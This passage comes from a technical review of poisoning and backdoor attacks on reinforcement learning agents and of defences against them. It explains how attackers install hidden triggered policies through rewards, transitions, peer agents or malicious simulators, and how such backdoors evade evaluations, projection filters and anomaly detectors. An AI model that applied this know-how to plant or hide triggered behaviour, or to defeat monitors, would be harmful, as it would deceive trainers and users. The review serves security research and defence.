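A follow-up experiment showed that reward can collapse even when the attacker has no target policy. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), Behzadan and Munir altered game screens to push agents away from their best action without steering them towards any particular alternative. The attacker knew the agents' weights, began once they were already playing Pong or Breakout well, and altered each screen with a fixed probability.

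| Probability of altering a screen | During training | Afterwards, on unaltered screens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.4 | Returns fell, then recovered | Almost as good as the original policy |
| 0.8 or 1 | Returns fell and did not recover | Much worse than the original policy |

The agents in the bottom row still played badly on unaltered screens, so the attack had done lasting damage to what they had learned. The recovery in the top row may depend on the DQN's memory of past records. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an agent can adapt only once this memory holds enough altered screens for the random batches to represent them adequately. The agents that recovered also withstood later attacks better than agents that had never seen an altered screen.

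To show that an attacker has induced a policy, a researcher would have to stop altering the screens and count how often the victim's actions match the target policy. In Pong, an agent that picks among the three actions at random matches any fixed target a third of the time, so the researcher would also need a baseline, ideally a victim trained on untargeted alterations of the same size. A target that no failing agent would follow by accident, such as an unusual way of winning, would make the result clearer.

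Later researchers adopted both the distinction and the measurement. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, separates policy induction from attacks that only stop the agent from learning the intended policy. Xu and Singh compared their victims' behaviour with the target policy, as did Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues. But both groups poisoned rewards, so their results can't show what the Pong agent learned.

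### Changing where actions lead

An attacker can also leave the rewards and observations unaltered and change the effects of the agent's actions. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a program that manages a shop's stock. Supply and demand determine how much stock is left the next day, so someone who can influence the market can change the program's transitions without touching its rewards.

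The attacker knows the true transition probabilities P̄ and looks for altered ones, P, that solve this problem:

minimise ‖P − P̄‖

subject to ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε, for every other policy π

and P(s′ | s, a) ≥ δ P̄(s′ | s, a), for every move

ρ is the average reward per step over an endless run, calculated under the altered probabilities. The last line obliges the attacker to keep at least a share δ of each original probability, so every move that was possible remains possible. As with reward poisoning, the attacker only has to compare π† with the policies that differ from it in one state.

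Even so, the problem is harder to solve than the one for rewards. An attacker who changes only the rewards can calculate in advance how often a policy visits each state, because those frequencies don't depend on the rewards. Changing the transitions alters the frequencies, and the constraints then multiply unknown frequencies by unknown transition probabilities. This makes the problem non-convex, so a search can end at a solution that changes the transitions more than necessary.

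There may also be no solution. If every action in every state gives the same reward, it makes no difference to the agent where its actions lead. The attack is also impossible if all the rewards differ from one another by less than ε.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that a solution exists under certain conditions by constructing one. The attacker finds the state with the lowest value under the target policy and redirects some of the unwanted moves there. Leaving aside the safety margin and δ, the share of moves to redirect is

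(the drop in Q-value that the attacker needs) / (the drop if every such move ended in the worst state)

In the warehouse, a right turn at the junction is worth 9 and a left turn 5, so the attacker has to lower the value of a right turn by slightly more than 4. Sending every right turn to a dead end worth 0 would lower it by 9, so the attacker has to redirect slightly more than 4/9 of the right turns, or about 44%.

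If the left turn were worth nothing, redirecting right turns could never make the left turn the better choice, because even the dead end would be no worse. Similarly, the general condition compares the target action with each unwanted action that the attacker needs to make less attractive. The target action's value must exceed the unwanted action's immediate reward plus the value of the worst state, by a margin that grows with ε and with the time the target policy takes to travel between distant states. An attack may exist even when this condition fails, since the attacker can also improve the outcomes of the target actions.

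An attacker who can also change the rewards without limit never faces this obstacle. If the rewards have a fixed range, the attacker may also have to override the agent's actions, as in the two-room example of Rangi and colleagues.

### What changing the dynamics costs

The construction also gives an upper limit on how much the attacker has to change any action's probabilities. Redirecting a share q of an action's moves changes its probabilities by up to 2q in total, because one set of probabilities falls by q and another rises by q. The largest change needed for any action is therefore at most twice the largest share redirected, which is about 0.89 in the warehouse.

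Rakhsha and colleagues' lower limit is much less informative:

‖P − P̄‖ ≥ ½ δα · χ / ‖V†‖

χ is the largest lead in Q-value that any unwanted action has over the target action, ‖V†‖ is the largest absolute value of any state under the target policy, and α measures how far the outcomes of any two actions overlap. In the paper's main experiment, α works out at 0.1 and δ is 0.0001, so ½δα is 0.000005. The formula then rules out almost nothing. The corresponding limit for reward poisoning doesn't contain δ, and in the same task its upper and lower limits differ by a factor of 20 if the attacker minimises the largest single change.

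The longer journal version, by Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together. It also extends the results to agents that discount later rewards. C_r is the price of changing a reward by 1, and C_p is the price of changing transition probabilities by a total of 1. Redirecting a move from state s to the worst state is cheaper than lowering the reward when

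γ · C_r · (V†(s) − V†(worst)) > 2C_p

The journal version's attack therefore first redirects moves away from the most valuable states, then lowers rewards to achieve the rest of the drop once redirection stops being worthwhile. With the weights used in the experiments, C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, and γ = 0.99, redirection achieves the same drop with a smaller weighted change than lowering rewards when the two states differ in value by more than about 0.67.

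The main experiments used a chain of four states in which the agent could go left or right. Each action worked as intended 90% of the time and otherwise sent the agent to a random state. The attacker wanted the agent to always go right. Attacks on rewards succeeded at every margin ε that Rakhsha and colleagues tried, though larger margins required more tampering. Attacks on transitions alone became impossible above a margin of 0.85 for an agent that maximised its average reward, and above 0.75 for one that discounted future rewards. Changing both rewards and transitions could require much less tampering than changing either alone.

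The cheaper attacks took longer to calculate, as the average computing times for longer and shorter chains show:

| What the attacker may change | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions | 3.09 s | 126.97 s |
| Both | 8.35 s | 273.20 s |
| Both, but only for unwanted actions | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

The restriction in the last row fixes how often the target policy visits each state, which makes the problem convex again and lets the attacker solve a separate small problem for each unwanted action. Against an agent that plans offline, the restricted attack requires larger changes than the unrestricted one. It is the better choice against an agent that learns while it acts because, as with reward attacks, the attacker changes nothing while the victim follows the target policy.

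For these online attacks, Rakhsha and colleagues measured the share of steps on which the victim departed from the target policy, the kind of evidence missing from the Pong experiment. Both this share and the average cost kept falling against UCRL, a no-regret learner, but levelled off against Q-learning with a constant exploration rate, because that learner never stops trying other actions. The largest environment in the online experiments had nine states, and the attacker knew everything about it.

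Li and colleagues tested an attack that replaces recorded next states with random draws from the possible ones and also changes the rewards. The attacker doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. In a maze, a Q-learning agent that would normally have turned right at the first square learned to go down instead, through squares that carried a penalty. The value of going down exceeded that of the alternatives by 1, the margin the attacker had set.

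In this test, the environment produced a record for every action in every square at each round, so neither the agent nor the attacker had to wait for rare moves. The random draws also limit the attacker. In the warehouse, where each turn leads to only one place, no other next state could be drawn. The maze experiment combined both kinds of change, so it doesn't show what false next states could do alone.

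### Working through another agent

Changing an environment's transitions may require control of a market or a building. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls only a second agent, the victim's peer. The peer's behaviour affects the victim's rewards and transitions, so the attacker can change the victim's task by changing how the peer behaves. The hostile peer is present while the victim learns, whereas earlier work on adversarial policies set a hostile opponent against a victim that had already finished training.

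The attacker wants to change the peer's default policy as little as possible. The attack succeeds if every nearly optimal response to the peer matches the target policy in the states the victim visits.

In a warehouse version of their smallest example, a second cart delivers parcels to dock A or dock B. The first cart earns 1 for going to the same dock as the second, r for staying where it is, and 0 for going to the other dock. By default the second cart always goes to A, so the first cart learns to go there too. The attacker controls the second cart and wants the first cart to stay where it is.

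If the second cart goes to A with probability q, the first cart can earn q by going to A or 1 − q by going to B. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the attacker can make staying put better by a margin ε only if its reward r is at least 0.5 + ε, and only by making the second cart unpredictable. An attacker who could change rewards would raise r to 1 + ε instead.

Suppose r is 0.7 and ε is 0.1. The successful attack that changes the second cart's policy least sends it to A 60% of the time and to B 40%. If we measure the change by adding up the changes in these probabilities, it is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Mohammadi and colleagues prove general lower and upper limits on the size of the change, which are 0.15 and 1.6 for this example. Their upper limit holds only for tasks in which the peer can't influence transitions and the victim visits every state when it follows the target policy.

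In longer tasks, the peer's choices affect both the victim's rewards and how often the victim reaches each state. The attacker can't adjust the two separately, as it could if it were free to rewrite the task. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-hard. They do this by translating a standard logic puzzle, finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, into a task for two agents. The attack problem is easy if the peer can't influence transitions between states.

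They use this easy case to search for attacks in general. Their method treats the visiting frequencies as fixed, improves the peer's policy slightly, recalculates the frequencies and repeats. They tested it on a navigation task with nine states and on a stockroom where the victim ordered goods and the attacker controlled demand. The attacks it found had a considerably lower cost than simple fixed strategies. The cost rose, or the search found no attack, when the victim was less exact about choosing its best policy or when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time. Larger steps made the search unreliable in the stockroom, where a change in demand can alter which states the victim reaches.

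For tasks with continuous positions, Mohammadi and colleagues alternately trained a neural network for the peer and another that modeled the victim. In one task, both agents moved along a line, and the victim earned more the closer it came to a goal. The target policy was to stop a little short of the goal. The victim couldn't pass the peer, so the peer could block it. In a two-dimensional version, where blocking is harder, the victim lost reward for coming close to the peer.

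For each setting, they trained five hostile peers, and then five new victims against each peer. They compared the victims' action probabilities with those of the target policy. When the training gave enough weight to the attack's success, the trained peers brought victims closer to the target policy than random or hand-written strategies did, but the results varied. On the plane, a peer trained against a victim that never learned did about as well. In the navigation task, no strategy did clearly better than the others.

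The comparison measures the victim's policy directly, but the researchers made it while the hostile peer was still present. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a victim would still stop short of the goal after the peer left. A victim that kept training would presumably learn to go further.

### What access each attack needs

| Channel | What the attacker controls | What the attacker uses | Evidence of an induced policy |
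|---|---|---|---|
| Observations (Behzadan and Munir) | Each screen, before the victim sees it | The victim's reward function and its stream of experience | Fall in reward only |
| Transitions (Rakhsha and colleagues) | Where each action leads during training | All true rewards and transition probabilities | Share of steps that depart from the target policy |
| Recorded next states and rewards (Li and colleagues) | The records the victim trains on | A list of which states can follow which | Learned Q-values in one maze |
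| Another agent (Mohammadi and colleagues) | The peer's behaviour during training | A model of the task, or a copy to practise in, with the victim's rewards | Difference from the target policy's action probabilities |

An attacker can also override the victim's actions. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* proves that this can make a standard learner, UCB-H, follow the attacker's policy most of the time, even if the attacker doesn't know the environment. The number of actions the attacker must override grows only with the logarithm of the training time. The two-room example shows that this method can't install every policy.

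Working through another agent is the least intrusive of these attacks. If the victim learns offline, the hostile agent only has to take part during data collection. However, the attacker has a narrower choice of target policies and may not be able to tell in advance whether the one it wants is possible. At the other extreme, whoever supplies an agent's training simulator can control the observations, transitions and other agents at once, and usually the rewards too.

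## Can an installed policy stay hidden until a trigger appears?

If an attacker trains the warehouse cart to turn left at the junction every time, someone may notice that it never reaches the loading dock. To avoid this, the attacker can install a backdoor, so that the cart takes its usual route and turns left only when it sees a particular sticker on the wall.

### The attacker's two aims

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, measure a backdoor by two quantities:

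attack success = average over states s of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))

loss of stealth = average over states s of |V⁺(s) − V(s)|

δ(s) is what the agent observes in state s when the trigger is present, and π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) is the probability that the backdoored policy then takes the target action a⁺. V⁺(s) is that policy's expected return from state s if no trigger ever appears, and V(s) is the expected return of a policy from the same training without the attack. The attacker wants the first quantity to be 1 and the second to be 0.

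The cart meets both aims. It earns 9 on every run without a sticker, just as a clean cart does, and only 5 when the sticker is there. A trainer who averages its return over runs without a sticker will get 9, whether there are a thousand runs or a million. The return in a test depends only on what the policy does with the observations that occur in the test, so measuring it can't distinguish two policies that act the same on all of them. For the same reason, a formal proof that covers only ordinary observations can't rule out a hidden trigger.

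Even if the trigger turns up by chance, the trainer may not notice its effect. If one run in a thousand included the sticker, the expected average would fall from 9 to 8.996, which is easy to miss when returns vary from run to run. The trainer could put up stickers deliberately, but a five-by-five grid of black and white squares has about 34 million possible patterns to try.

Counting safety violations has the same weakness as measuring returns. *PNAct* (2025) models a policy that satisfies its safety constraints in every episode without a trigger and violates them in episodes with one.

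The harm may not be obvious even while it is happening. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the triggered action yields a reward of 1 immediately, while the correct action yields nothing at first and γ/(1 − γ) later. With γ = 0.99, an agent that takes the triggered action once gains 1 immediately but loses 99 in later reward, and a monitor that tracked only immediate rewards would record an improvement.

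### Fixed rewards

TrojDRL (Kiourti et al., 2019) was one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. During training, the attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the agent's observations. On those steps, the agent receives a reward of +c for the attacker's target action and −c for any other. The original experiments on Atari games used c = 1.

In the warehouse, c = 1 is too small. A left turn at the sticker would earn 1 and end the run. A right turn would earn −1 and then lead to the dock, for a total of −1 + 9 = 8, so the cart would keep turning right. The attack works only if c is greater than 4.5.

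A very large c causes a different problem. Suppose the sticker appears on one in ten arrivals at the junction and c is 50. Circling through the aisle until a sticker appears is then worth about 15, while going to the dock is worth only 9. In a test without stickers, the cart would circle forever, and the trainer would see that something was wrong.

A value of 5 would work here, but if the reward at the dock were 100, the attacker would need more than 45. *SleeperNets* proves that no fixed c works for every task. For any c and any frequency of triggers, there is a task in which the target action is not the best one, and another in which the agent learns a longer route because it offers more chances to collect the false reward.

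Rathbun, Amato and Oprea found the same dilemma when they retested a version of TrojDRL on a car-racing game. With the smaller of two reward sizes, the agent took the target action on 18% of triggered observations and kept 96% of its normal return. With the larger size, it took the target action on 73% of them but kept only 27% of its return.

### Rewards that cancel the future

The SleeperNets attack replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on what the agent can expect to earn next. In a triggered state, the agent receives

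r′ = [a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

where the bracket is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and V(s′) is the expected return from the next state. The agent then goes on to earn that expected return, which contributes γV(s′) and cancels the second term. Its total is 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else, however valuable the alternatives were. When the cart turns right at the sticker, it receives 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9, and the 9 that it later earns at the dock brings the total to zero. A left turn is worth 1.

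A second correction, on the step before the trigger, removes the agent's incentive to circle by giving it the return it would have expected if the trigger had not appeared.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove two theorems about the altered task. A policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and it is optimal in ordinary states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. The proofs assume that triggered observations never occur naturally, that each one corresponds to exactly one ordinary state, and that the attacker knows the current policy's expected returns. In practice the attacker estimates these returns from finished episodes, which requires access to the machine that trains the agent. The theorems describe only the best policy, which the victim's training algorithm still has to find.

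In the experiments, the installed policy stayed hidden until the trigger appeared. Across six tasks, including driving, robot navigation and bitcoin trading, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered observations, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. The retested version of TrojDRL succeeded on 57% to 99.8%. To measure success, the researchers recorded an ordinary episode, added the trigger to every observation and calculated how often the policy would choose the target action. The success rate therefore measures how reliably the trigger works but not how much damage it does.

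### Staying within the normal range of rewards

SleeperNets does not limit the size of its rewards. In the game Q\*bert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. A trainer could detect both attacks by flagging any reward outside the normal range, and many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, show that this limit can defeat both attacks. In their example, the target action ends the run, while the alternative leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.9, the alternative is worth 9, but the attacker can add at most 1 to the target action. Some versions of TrojDRL also override the agent's choice to make it try the target action more often, but this does not raise the action's value.

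The inception attack gets around the limit by falsifying what the target action leads to. In its formal model, whenever the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, the environment responds as if the agent had taken the best available action. The attacker imitates this by editing the agent's stored records. For example, the attacker changes the record of a successful right turn by the cart to show a left turn in front of the sticker. The cart then learns that turning left at the sticker leads to the aisle and is worth 9. A small reward change within the normal range makes the left turn look better than the right.

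Under the paper's theorems, which are similar to those for SleeperNets, the target action is the best one in every triggered state, and an optimal policy stays optimal in ordinary states. However, the proof of the first theorem ignores the limits on the altered reward. With those limits, the target action may only tie with the best ordinary action. This happens, for instance, when the previous and current rewards are both at the minimum, as on most steps of a game that rarely gives rewards. The attack in the experiments avoids such ties because it changes rewards by more than the attack in the formal model does.

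The experiments held all three attacks to the normal range of rewards:

| Task | Inception | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robot car | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Defending a computer network | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Merging on a motorway | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

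The agents still played well without the trigger. They averaged 18,381 points in Q\*bert and 583 in Pacman, compared with 17,322 and 629 for unpoisoned agents in figures that the group published later. When the researchers left out the falsified actions in the network task, success fell from 93% to below 5%, so those actions matter more than the rewards. The motorway task may have been harder to attack because its rewards are never negative, which leaves the attacker no way to penalise other actions, and because a crash ends the episode immediately.

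As with the cart's edited log, a trainer could expose the false actions by comparing the training records with a separate, protected record of the agent's choices.

### A simulator that never touches the rewards

All of these attacks require the attacker to alter the rewards during training. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who publishes a simulator for others to train in. Many robot simulators only receive actions and return states, and the trainer's own code calculates the rewards. The developer can't see or change those rewards and doesn't know what task the trainer has in mind.

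The Daze attack relies on random actions being a poor strategy in almost any task worth training for. When the trigger appears and the agent takes an action other than the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's choices with random actions for a while. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator carries out whatever the agent would have done without the trigger.

Suppose the cart trains in such a simulator. If it turns right at the sticker, it then moves at random, which earns about 6 if the random movement lasts until the end of the run. If it turns left, the simulator secretly sends it right instead, and it earns the usual 9. The rewards are all genuine, and the cart learns to turn left at the sticker. In the real warehouse, turning left takes the cart left, and it earns 5.

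Like the attacks in the previous section, Daze induces a policy by changing where actions lead, but it does so only around the trigger, which leaves the rest of the policy intact. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in the altered task always takes the target action in triggered states and is also optimal in the original task. Their theorems assume that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy, which is false if every action in some state is equally good. They argue that the attack should still work as long as the agent may later reach a state where random actions do harm.

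The researchers tested Daze on nine simulated tasks. On four Atari games, it succeeded on 97.6% to 99.9% of triggered observations. On five tasks with continuous actions, where success meant coming close to the target action, it succeeded on 92.3% to 98.5%. The poisoned agents kept at least 89% of the normal return, and on some tasks scored higher than unpoisoned ones. TrojDRL and SleeperNets did much worse on most of the continuous tasks, but the researchers had to adapt both attacks, since neither was designed for such actions. In three of the continuous tasks, the trigger was an artificial signal added to the agent's input, which is easier to learn than a trigger in a camera image.

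The other two continuous tasks used images from a depth camera, and the researchers transferred the policies to physical robots. A small wheeled robot had learned to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, but it accelerated and crashed when the trigger was in view. A second robot had learned to carry a ball to a table, but when the trigger was in view it turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball.

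As far as the researchers know, nobody had previously triggered a reinforcement learning backdoor on a physical robot. The evidence is photographs, videos and a comparison of the first robot's speeds in two runs. The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% for these tasks come from simulation, and the paper's main text reports none for the physical robots. The demonstration shows that a backdoor can still work after the move from a simulator to a physical robot, at least when the simulator closely resembles the real setting, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

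### Filtering the trigger out

Bharti and colleagues propose a defence for someone who has downloaded a policy and lacks the resources to train a new one. The defence filters every observation before it reaches the policy, without looking for the backdoor.

The user first runs the policy in an environment known to be free of triggers and records the observations. A standard calculation then finds the directions in which these observations vary, which form the "safe subspace". If the cart's camera had three pixels and the third was always black, all the variation would lie in the first two. Once the policy is deployed, the filter projects each observation onto the safe subspace. In this example, that would set the third pixel back to black and remove any trigger that lit up only that pixel.

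The theorem bounds how much return the filtered policy can lose compared with the best policy, even while an attacker is using the trigger:

loss ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

L limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change between similar observations. D is the total number of directions, d is the number the filter keeps, and each λ is the variance of clean observations in a discarded direction. ε is the error from using a limited sample, and it shrinks as the user collects more clean observations. The central assumption is that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions.

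The bound is loose when the discount factor γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can return more than 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the bound is 10,000. Unless the discarded directions contain almost no variation, the bound allows a loss larger than the maximum possible return.

The filter did much better than this in two Atari games. With enough clean observations, it restored the backdoored policies' normal performance while the trigger was present. For Boxing, where the agent reads 32 bytes of the game's memory, a few dozen observations were enough. Breakout uses images with 28,224 values, and the researchers collected about 33,000 observations. Keeping too many or too few directions reduced performance. Bentham's Gaze's *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (2024) objects that the defence takes a lot of computing time. For Breakout, a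 direct projection needs roughly 800 million multiplications at every step.

An attacker who knows about the filter can avoid it. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato applied the projection to triggered images from Q\*bert and found that it left a visible mark. They then trained the policy to respond to that mark instead of the original trigger. When the agent is deployed, the attacker shows the original trigger and the filter turns it into the mark. The defence had cut the success of an ordinary trigger to 18% while the agent kept a high return. Against the adapted attack, every filter setting either let the attack through or ruined the agent's play. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the directions the filter discards. A trigger that leaves a mark doesn't meet that assumption, and an attacker is free to choose one.

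### Detecting the backdoor

Other defences try to find the trigger or detect when it takes effect. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats the unknown trigger as the solution to an optimisation problem. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo and colleagues, 2023) deals with competitive games, in which the trigger can be a sequence of moves by an opponent. SHINE (2024) identifies suspicious steps after an episode has finished. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes what these methods require and proposes a method that raises an alarm during the episode.

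| Method | What it relies on | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Optimisation can reconstruct the trigger; needs a clean environment and the policy's value network | Rathbun, Oprea and Amato say that adapted triggers defeat it, but report a test only of the projection filter |
| PolicyCleanse | The trigger is an opponent's behaviour | No better than chance when the backdoor is a separate program |
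| SHINE | The whole episode is available | Too late to stop the triggered action |
| PolicyGuard | Triggered steps look unlike the agent's clean behaviour; needs a clean environment | Many false alarms when triggers are rare |

PolicyGuard records 20,000 clean episodes and fits them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The uncertainty is low for steps that resemble the recorded ones and high for unfamiliar ones. The model needs complete episodes, so the method joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded episodes and combines the resulting uncertainties into a score. Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps score higher than ordinary ones on average if the model has learned what clean behaviour looks like, but any particular triggered step may not stand out.

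In tests on seven games, PolicyGuard scored a randomly chosen triggered step higher than a randomly chosen ordinary step about 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It worked about as well when the backdoor was a second policy switched on by a simple rule, rather than part of the neural network. STRIP, a method borrowed from image classification, did slightly better than PolicyGuard on learned backdoors with visual triggers, at 90%, but did no better than chance against the second policy.

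The inception attack didn't defeat PolicyGuard either. In Pong, the method caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones. The test data contained equal numbers of steps from clean and backdoored policies, which is far from what an agent would encounter in real use. If 10 steps in 10,000 were triggered, the same rates would give about 8 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, too many for a user to stop the agent at every alarm.

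Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and chooses target actions close to the agent's normal ones. In two games, the attacker had to poison more than 40% of the training data to install the backdoor, and at that level the agent played worse and its triggered steps became easy to detect. This is a better test than most defences have had, though it covers only one way an attacker could adapt.

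### Checking the simulator and its supplier

The projection filter, BIRD and PolicyGuard all start from clean experience. A trainer who collects that experience in a malicious simulator will also record the trigger. The filter might then treat the trigger's directions as safe, and PolicyGuard might learn to treat triggered steps as normal.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* concludes that no existing defence applies directly to Daze, because clean data are unavailable when the environment is hostile. This conclusion is too strong for a trainer who also has a physical robot or a second simulator, since either could supply clean observations. However, collecting thousands of episodes on a robot would be slow and might be dangerous, which is usually why people train in simulators.

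Rathbun, Lin and colleagues recommend simulators that are open source or built in-house, so that the trainer can inspect the code. They admit that inspection can miss an attack. Trainers often randomize a simulator's images and physics so that the policy will cope with the real world, and an attacker could hide both the trigger and the random actions among these variations. In earlier papers, the group recommended isolating the training machine to prevent attacks that edit rewards or stored records, but isolation doesn't help if the trainer installs the hostile simulator on that machine.

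A trainer could also replay the same states and actions in a simulator from another supplier and look for steps where the results differ, but none of these papers tests this. The comparison would have to allow for the ordinary differences between two simulators. It would also have to cover thousands of steps, because Daze substituted random actions on only 0.3% of training steps in one of the robot tasks.

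## Can an agent learn well from rewards that may be poisoned?

A trainer who suspects poisoning but has no clean copy of the rewards has to train on the possibly poisoned ones. If the observed rewards could have come from any original rewards, no policy is safe, so every defence requires either an assumed limit on the attacker or another source of information.

### Working backwards from a minimal attack

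In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem and colleagues assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that will lead the agent to adopt the attacker's target policy. The defender knows the transition probabilities but sees only the altered rewards. The defender works out which original rewards such an attack could have turned into the observed ones, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst of these cases.

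Take the earlier example with one state and two actions. The observed rewards are 0.45 and 0.55, and the attacker's margin is 0.1. If the attacker minimised the squared changes, it lowered the first reward and raised the second by the same amount. The original rewards were therefore 0.45 + t and 0.55 − t, where t is zero or more. An agent that picks the first action with probability p can expect

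p(0.45 + t) + (1 − p)(0.55 − t) = 0.55 − 0.1p + (2p − 1)t

If p is below ½, the last term is negative, and a large enough t could make the result arbitrarily bad. If p is ½ or more, the worst case is t = 0, and the smallest such p, ½, is best. The agent should therefore choose each action half the time, which guarantees 0.5 for every t. If the original rewards were 1 and 0, an undefended agent would always take the second action and get 0.

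An agent that always took the first action would get 1 in that case, but only 0.45 if nobody had poisoned the rewards. A worst-case defence gives up the chance of a large gain to avoid that small loss.

The general theorem depends on the attacker's thrift. Suppose the agent follows the target policy except that it takes another action a in one state s. A minimal attack holds this alternative back only as far as it must, so any alternative that the attack had to hold back ends up exactly ε behind the target policy. The possible original rewards are then

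R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) · (ψ(s, a) − ψ†), with every α(s, a) at zero or above

R̂ is the observed rewards. The sum covers the alternative policies that are exactly ε behind the target policy. ψ† lists how often the target policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. ψ(s, a) is the same list for the alternative policy. In the two-action example, the bracket is (1, −1) and α is t.

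The defender looks for the policy with the highest observed return among those whose own list ψ satisfies

(ψ(s, a) − ψ†) · ψ ≥ 0

for each of these alternatives. Every term that the attacker may have removed then adds zero or more to the policy's return, so the true return is at least as high as the observed one. In the two-action example, the condition is p ≥ ½. The problem is a linear program.

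Banihashem and colleagues illustrate the result with a chain of four states, scoring each policy by its return multiplied by 1 − γ. Under the true rewards, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's target policy −0.42 and the defence's policy 0.03.

The guarantee compares the defended policy's true return with its observed return, but a trainer may also want to know whether the defence is better than doing nothing. In their 2021 preprint, Banihashem and colleagues prove that if actions don't affect the next state, the defended policy falls short of the best policy by roughly half as much as the target policy does, provided the defended and target policies score similarly on the observed rewards. In the two-action example, the shortfall is 0.5 instead of 1. In some tasks where actions do affect the next state, the defended policy can do worse than the target policy by an arbitrarily large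 amount, depending on the original rewards.

### When the attacker doesn't behave as expected

A defender who doesn't know the margin has to set an upper limit on it. If the limit is 0.05, the observed gap of 0.1 looks too large to come from an attack, so the agent accepts the rewards and follows the target policy. Setting the limit too high does no harm if the rewards were poisoned, because the agent can infer the margin from the smallest observed gap. But if the rewards of 0.45 and 0.55 were genuine, the agent would get 0.5 instead of 0.55.

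An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it. If the limit is 0.2, the attacker could use a margin of 0.3 and report rewards of 0.35 and 0.65. This increases the size of the attack from 0.78 to 0.92, and the defence stops working altogether.

The attacker can also change the rewards slightly more than necessary. In another of the paper's examples, an attack changes the rewards of three actions from 10, 3 and 9 to 7, 8 and 7, so that the second looks best by a margin of 1. The defender picks each action a third of the time and earns about 7.3 on average, instead of the 3 it would earn by always picking the second. If the attacker lowers the last reward slightly further, to 6.9, that action no longer sits exactly on the margin. The defender then treats its reward as genuine and splits its choices equally between the other two actions. It expects 7.5 but gets 6.5, which is still much better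 than 3, but the guarantee no longer holds.

Random noise has a similar effect. When Banihashem and colleagues added noise to the poisoned rewards in two navigation tasks, the defence missed some of the altered actions. Looser matching helped, but without noise it can pick out unaltered actions. On average, the defence still beat the target policy in both tasks.

The defender also needs to know what the attacker was minimising. If it was the sum of the squared or absolute changes to the rewards, efficient defences with guarantees exist. If it was the largest single change, some observed rewards allow no guarantee, because minimising that change leaves the others mostly undetermined. If the defender knows only that the attacker used one of a broad family of measures, which includes the first two but not the third, finding the best defence is NP-hard. A simple alternative is to avoid every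 target action and otherwise follow the observed rewards, which ensures that the true return is at least the observed one.

### Tolerating a limited amount of corruption

McMahan and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to assume the victim knows the attacker's exact algorithm. Corruption-robust learning does not require this knowledge and allows any attack strategy, as long as the total amount of corruption is limited.

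Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, let an attacker control the rewards and transitions in C episodes. The learner is not told C or which episodes these are. Efficient learners usually explore optimistically, trying whichever action could still turn out to be best. A burst of false rewards at the start can make a good action look bad to such a learner, which may then hardly ever try it again. In bandits, a learner can protect itself by choosing at random among the actions it has not yet ruled out. In tasks with several steps, the same method can lead to regret that is exponential in the length of an episode.

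Lykouris and colleagues combine the two approaches by running several learners in parallel, each with a different tolerance for corruption. The less tolerant learners find good actions quickly, and the more tolerant ones correct the less tolerant learners' mistakes. The total regret grows roughly as C√T over T steps.

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) replaces the product with a sum, so that regret grows roughly as √T + C, where C is now the total size of the corruption. With a million rounds and C = 100, and ignoring other factors, the product is 100,000 and the sum is 1,100. The learner still explores unfamiliar situations, but it gives records from them less weight when it fits its estimates. A false reward does the most damage in those situations because there are few other records to offset it.

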